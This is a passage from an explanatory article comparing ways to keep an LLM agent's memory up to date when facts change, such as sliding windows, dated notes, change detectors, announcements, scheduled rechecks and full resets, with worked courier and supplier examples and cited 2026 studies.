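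### Remedies and their costs

The courier and supplier examples show where each remedy helps and what it costs.

| Remedy | Courier rates stay fixed | Supplier's price has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Estimates stay noisy | Recovers as new invoices fill the window |
| Dated or expiring notes | Dates are cheap, but expiry discards good evidence | Works if the model acts on the date |
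| External change detector | Occasional false alarms | One invoice is enough |
| Announcement | No announcement, so no cost | Immediate, if somebody knows and tells the agent |
| Scheduled recheck | Every recheck is wasted | Outdated for half an interval on average |
| Full reset | Discards a useful record | Removes the old price and everything else |

Sliding windows are simple but have the same weakness as a fixed discount factor. A window of 19 results estimates a courier's rate about as accurately as a discount factor of 0.9, and its average price would pass £12 only after 10 new invoices.

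Dates help only if the model uses them. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, a general reminder about elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed examples helped a few reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, and further training on people's judgements greatly improved open models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) has the model list the candidate facts, then applies an explicit rule in a separate stage to choose among them. On histories of 262,000 tokens, this raised accuracy on single-fact questions by 21 points over another pipeline with the same retrieved evidence. It brought no gain on a second benchmark, so the evidence covers only facts with clear version information.

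Software can also weaken a memory when something contradicts it. *FadeMem* (2026) multiplies the strength of a contradicted memory by

exp(−ρ × g),

where ρ sets the strength of the effect and g is the age gap between the two memories as a share of a chosen window, up to 1. With ρ = 2 and a gap of half the window, the old memory keeps 37% of its strength. The formula takes no account of which memory is right, so a single mistaken report weakens a correct memory just as much as a true update would. Contradiction isn't the only trigger either, because the system also lowers the importance of an older memory when a similar, compatible one arrives.

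Change detectors suit noisy results. If courier A's late deliveries rose from 10% to 50%, a detector given both rates and set to allow one false alarm per 10,000 parcels would need about 18 parcels to detect the change. An agent that averaged new results with those from 500 earlier parcels would need about 170 new parcels to switch couriers. In practice, the new rate is rarely known in advance, so detection would usually take longer.

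**Announcements** avoid this delay, and Dudley and colleagues found that advance notice improved forecasts. But adding the new price to an agent's input may not be enough if the old one remains there, as Qwen2.5's errors show. Whoever announces a change should also have the software retire the old note. For tools, this requires storing the tool's version with each lesson, which *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls essential but rarely implemented. A program can also catch some mismatches as they occur. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026), a repair step raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on altered tools from 71.7% to 81.3% on one benchmark and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another, with no observed harm to calls that were already correct.

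**Rechecks** are necessary for facts that the agent doesn't otherwise see, such as a rival's price. Suppose each check costs c, a change has probability h per order, and acting on an outdated price loses L per order. For rare changes, the average cost is lowest with a check about every

√(2c/(hL))

orders. If a check costs 5p, an outdated price loses £2 per order and prices change once every 500 orders, the agent should check every 5 orders. If they change once every 50,000, it should check every 50. A single schedule for all facts would therefore check some too often and others too seldom.

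Full resets are hard to justify unless almost everything has changed. In the tool experiment, rebuilding the library used 44% to 65% more tokens than updating it and gave worse results with both models. Qiao and colleagues' system for targeted updates also keeps skills whose tools have disappeared. It marks them inactive and restores them if the tools return.
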